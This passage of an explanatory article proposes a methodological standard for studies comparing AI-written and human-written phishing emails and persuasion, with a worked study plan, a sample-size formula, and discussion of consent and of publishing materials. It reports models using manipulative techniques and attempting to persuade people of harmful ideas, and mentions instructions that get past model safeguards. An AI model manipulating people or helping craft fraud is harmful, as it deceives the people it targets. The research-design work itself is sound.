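The cards also varied in strength. Gemini had its smallest effect in the health studies, where the cards were presented as focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference between topics. A developer that looked only at the ratio might conclude that its model is safer on health when it was actually compared with stronger cards.

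### A minimum standard

These nine requirements would prevent most of the problems in the studies so far:

1. State the question, because it determines the right baseline and whether to randomise the recipients or the attackers.
2. Match tailoring, topic and sender across authors, so that only the author differs.
3. Use many lures per condition, at least ten and preferably 20 or more. With one or two, an unusually good email can decide the result.
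4. Describe the human authors, including their number, experience, pay, information and time. The word "expert" alone doesn't show how strong the baseline was. Whoever instructs the AI needs the same description.
5. Fix the outcomes and the equivalence margin in advance, and register them publicly. Otherwise researchers can choose between clicks, passwords and reports after seeing which looks best, and "as effective as" has no definite meaning.
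6. Report counts and denominators for every lure. Readers can correct the Braunschweig study's ratio from 2.7 to 1.8 only because the team published its counts.
7. Include genuine messages on the same topics. Without them, a study can't show how well people tell either author's emails from honest ones.
8. Print the briefing word for word. A summary such as "participants knew they were in a study about email" hides whether they had reason to expect phishing.
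9. Name the exact model and its settings, and give the dates on which it wrote the emails and the team sent them. "ChatGPT" has referred to many different models.

The standard doesn't set a minimum number of participants, because the number needed depends on the claim. A small study can meet all nine requirements if it draws modest conclusions.

### Applying it to a study plan

Suppose a security team wants to know whether AI writes phishing emails as well as people do. It plans to send 200 employees an AI-written email tailored to the recipient, and another 200 a generic template that a colleague wrote last year. If the AI emails get more clicks, the cause could be the tailoring, the topic or the template's age.

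The table applies the standard to this plan. The times are rough guesses.

| Requirement | Change to the plan | Total recipients | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask whether AI is as good as professionals at writing emails tailored to a department | 400 | 1 day |
| Matching | Give both authors the same facts, topic and sender | 400 | 1 week |
| Many lures | Use 20 topics, each with an AI email and a human one | 400 | 2 weeks |
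| Human authors | Hire five outside professionals to write four emails each, with an hour per email | 400 | None (20 hours of paid work, during the same 2 weeks) |
| Margin and outcomes | Choose a margin of 3 points, count clicks among everyone assigned an email, and recruit more organisations | 6,000 | 9 weeks |
| Counts | Publish results for all 40 emails | 6,000 | 2 days |
| Genuine messages | Send honest emails on the same topics to another 1,000 people | 7,000 | 1 week |
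| Briefing | Print it in full | 7,000 | None |
| Model and dates | Record them | 7,000 | None |

The study now needs 7,000 recipients instead of 400 and takes about four months instead of three weeks. The equivalence margin accounts for most of the increase, and most of the other requirements add very little.

The number of recipients depends on the number of topics, because AI may do better on some topics than on others. Let p be the click rate, m the margin, k the number of topics and s the standard deviation of the gap between AI and human emails from one topic to another. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the authors really are equal, each author needs about this many recipients:

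n = 2p(1 − p) / [ (m / 2.93)² − s²/k ]

The university experiment by Bethany and colleagues suggests that s is about 2 points, but it had only three topics and one professional. This plan has five professionals of varying ability, so 3 points is a safer assumption. With a click rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, the formula gives:

| Topics | Recipients per author |
|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | No number is enough |
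| 10 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 3,000 |
| 40 | 2,200 |

Going from 10 topics to 20 costs ten more hours of professional writing and saves about 18,000 recipients across the two authors. (The true numbers are somewhat higher, especially with few topics, because the team also has to estimate s from its own data.)

Choosing a question that doesn't require individually tailored emails saves even more time. If the team had kept the AI's individual tailoring, the professionals would have had to tailor 3,000 emails by hand, which would take 1,650 hours at the 33 minutes per person that Heiding and colleagues measured.

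If the team can't recruit more organisations, it could send the same 40 emails to 1,000 people. That would measure the gap between AI and the professionals to within about 4 points. It couldn't support a claim of equivalence within 3 points, but it would still be more informative than the original plan.

### Realism or consent?

The best argument for testing people without their consent is that an unrealistic test can mislead everyone who relies on it. If researchers' caution makes AI fraud look weaker than it is, that caution harms the people who later lose money to such fraud. Many employers already send their staff fake phishing messages, so a researcher who changes the wording adds little risk.

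However, consent protects people from risks that researchers fail to foresee. People also have an interest in not being manipulated for someone else's research, even when no measurable harm follows. That interest is stronger in a conversation, because someone may reveal private things to a made-up person.

Akbulut and colleagues tried a compromise. Participants knew they were in a study but believed that the charities, investment funds and supplements were real. Afterwards, the team explained the deception in a video and in writing, and participants had to pass a quiz on the explanation. The deception made the study less realistic, because the team stopped participants from leaving the browser window in case they looked up the invented charities. Outside a study, people can look things up, which is one of the best defences against manipulation.

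No ethical study can set out to cause significant harm, even if participants consent. But the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers therefore have to measure small losses and argue about what those imply about the risk of significant harm.

Testing staff without asking for consent first seems justified for the sake of realism when the study sends a single harmless email in a workplace that already runs phishing tests, provided that an ethics board agrees and staff learn about the study afterwards. Consent seems more important than realism when conversations last days or weeks, and researchers should then accept a less realistic result.

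### Should researchers publish the emails?

Publishing a study's materials lets readers see flaws that a summary would hide. Readers can spot the odd date in the control email from Heiding and colleagues' 2024 experiment only because the team printed the email. A paper that described it only as "a typical phishing email" would have looked much stronger. Other teams also need the materials to repeat an experiment. One old email about a university project is of little use to criminals, who already have plenty of phishing emails and can generate more with a model.

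The argument against publication is that research can give criminals proof of what works, which they otherwise lack. An archive of phishing emails doesn't show which ones people clicked on, but a good experiment ranks them. Instructions and software are more dangerous than finished emails because they can be reused on any number of new targets. Publishing a tool like the one Heiding and colleagues built would save each fraudster who used it about 260 hours of skilled work. Instructions that get past a model's safeguards could also be used for other crimes.

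Each argument is right about some materials. Researchers can safely publish the briefing, the survey questions, the counts, the control emails and a description of each lure's topic, cues and level of tailoring. They should withhold working tools, profiles of real people and any instructions that defeat safeguards. The AI emails are harder to decide on, but a few examples with names and links removed would usually be enough.

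Withholding the instructions makes it harder to judge how much expert help the AI had. Researchers can partly make up for this by reporting who wrote the instructions and how long they took, and by letting an independent reviewer read them in confidence. Researchers who study persuasion have less reason to withhold their materials. For example, the cards that Akbulut and colleagues published contain ordinary political arguments, such as those for and against farm subsidies.

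### Strict or fast?

A four-month study, followed by months of peer review, may describe a model that nobody uses any more. A company deciding whether to release a model next month needs an answer now, and a rough answer may be better than none. Some researchers therefore use automated tests, which can cover new models quickly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports how often models try to persuade people of harmful ideas. It found that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had got worse.

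How often a model tries to manipulate people may not indicate how well it succeeds. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only a goal, yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. An automated test can help a developer decide which models to test on people first, but it can't replace testing on people.

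The strongest argument for strict standards is that people keep citing weak results after newer models have replaced the ones tested. Microsoft was still publishing the figures of 54% and 12% a year after Heiding and colleagues posted them. A careful study of an old model is at least still a reliable record of what that model could do.

Much of the delay is avoidable, because most of the preparation in the invented plan needs to happen only once. The team could reuse the topics, the professionals' emails, the outcome measures and the participating organisations, and have each new model write 20 emails from the same facts. It would have to send the professionals' emails again each time, to recipients who hadn't seen them before, because an old click rate is a poor baseline for a new model. A repeat might then take three or four weeks.
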